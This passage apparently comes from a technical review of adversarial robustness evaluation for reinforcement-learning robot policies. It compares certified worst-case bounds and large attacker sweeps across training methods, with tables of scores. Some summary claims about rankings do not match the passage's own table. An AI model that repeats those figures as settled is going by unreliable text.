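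The tree search can sometimes determine the worst case exactly, which GWC cannot do. For a wide range of radii, the search's certified lower bound equaled the smoothed policy's score under PGD, which establishes the worst case for the start state tested, at the chosen confidence level. Such matches are more likely when scores are small whole numbers, as they are here. Agents with the same score under PGD sometimes had very different certified bounds, so PGD scores alone did not reveal differences in what could be proved.

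The search took from a few hours to five days, depending on the agent and the noise. Computing the bounds from whole noisy runs usually took less than three hours, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds do not cover an attacker who adapts to what happens during the run.

### Robot policies under thousands of attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on three robots. Against each method on each robot, they ran 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 of the learned attackers from 2021, and 432 versions of Robust Sarsa, a 2020 attack guided by a separately trained Q-network. The attacks took about 33,000 CPU-hours in total.

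The next table compares the lowest scores from these tests with those Liang and colleagues found in 2022. WocaR-RL already included a penalty for inconsistent actions in 2022, so the 2026 column gives scores for the version with the SA penalty that Andam and colleagues added.

| Robot | Training method | Lowest score, 2022 | Lowest score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA | 2,512 | 3,796 |
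| HalfCheetah | RADIAL | 2,674 | 4,028 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,269 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | SA | 856 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 1,439 | 859 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL with penalty | 2,390 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | SA | 1,042 | 401 |
| Walker2d | RADIAL | 1,395 | 543 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL with penalty | 2,722 | 4,444 |

WocaR-RL still ranks first among the three methods on every robot, though its lead over SA on Hopper is now only 22 points. The order changes only on Hopper, where SA moves ahead of RADIAL.

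Several scores rose even though Andam and colleagues used far more attackers. More attackers can't raise the lowest score of a fixed policy, so differences between the policies must account for much of the change. Each group trained its own agents. Liang and colleagues selected agents with medium performance from 30 per method, while Andam and colleagues reported the agent that did best under attack.

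The best attack also changed. In 2022, PA-AD gave the lowest score for 21 of 24 combinations of robot and training method. In 2026 it did so for only 3, and Robust Sarsa for 13. Liang and colleagues had tried only 30 versions of Robust Sarsa, so the wider search in 2026 may have helped it. Using PA-AD alone would have missed the lowest score in most of the 2026 tests, though often by a small margin.

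Agreement between different attacks gives some reassurance. On HalfCheetah, the three types of attack lowered the score of WocaR-RL with the penalty to 4,397, 4,458 and 4,469. For RaC-Mono on Walker2d, the lowest scores were 1,603, 2,667 and 3,108, so two of the three searches missed much more damaging attacks.

The 2026 results also cast doubt on how much the critic contributes to WocaR-RL's robustness. Liang and colleagues considered the decisive part of the method to be worst-case policy optimization, which uses the critic. When they removed the penalty for inconsistent actions, WocaR-PPO still did better than the ATLA methods on Hopper. But when Andam and colleagues trained WocaR-RL without the SA penalty, it had the lowest score of all eight methods on every robot. One possible reason is that Γ stays large without the penalty, so the critic's values are very low whatever the policy does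 and are little help in improving it.

WocaR-RL compares better with PA-ATLA, which trains the policy against a PA-AD attacker, when both train for the same number of steps. On Ant, WocaR-RL's lowest score in 2022 was 3,164, close to PA-ATLA's 2,986. PA-ATLA scored 1,765 when Liang and colleagues stopped its training after 7.5 million steps, the number WocaR-RL used.

### The methods side by side

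In this table, "too low" means the result can be below the true worst-case reward but not above it, if the conditions in the guarantee column hold. "Smoothing" refers to the bounds from whole noisy runs.

| Method | Data needed | Action types | Direction of error | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWC | Live environment, policy weights | Finite list | Too high or too low | None | One greedy run per episode |
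| AWC | Simulator that can restore states, policy weights | Finite list | Too low | Lower bound from one start state, if policy and environment are deterministic | Exponential in the number of uncertified decisions |
| Worst-attack critic | Stored transitions that include harmful actions, policy weights | Finite or continuous | Too low if exact; either way once trained | Only for exact values with valid network bounds | Training an extra network |
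| Return-drop bound | Log of nominal play, policy weights, largest possible reward | Finite, or continuous with a random policy | Too low, often by the whole reward range | Lower bound on discounted reward, up to sampling error | Network bounds at each logged state |
| Smoothing | Thousands of noisy runs | Finite or continuous | Too low | Holds for the noisy policy at a chosen confidence level, against perturbations fixed in advance | About 10,000 runs per noise level |
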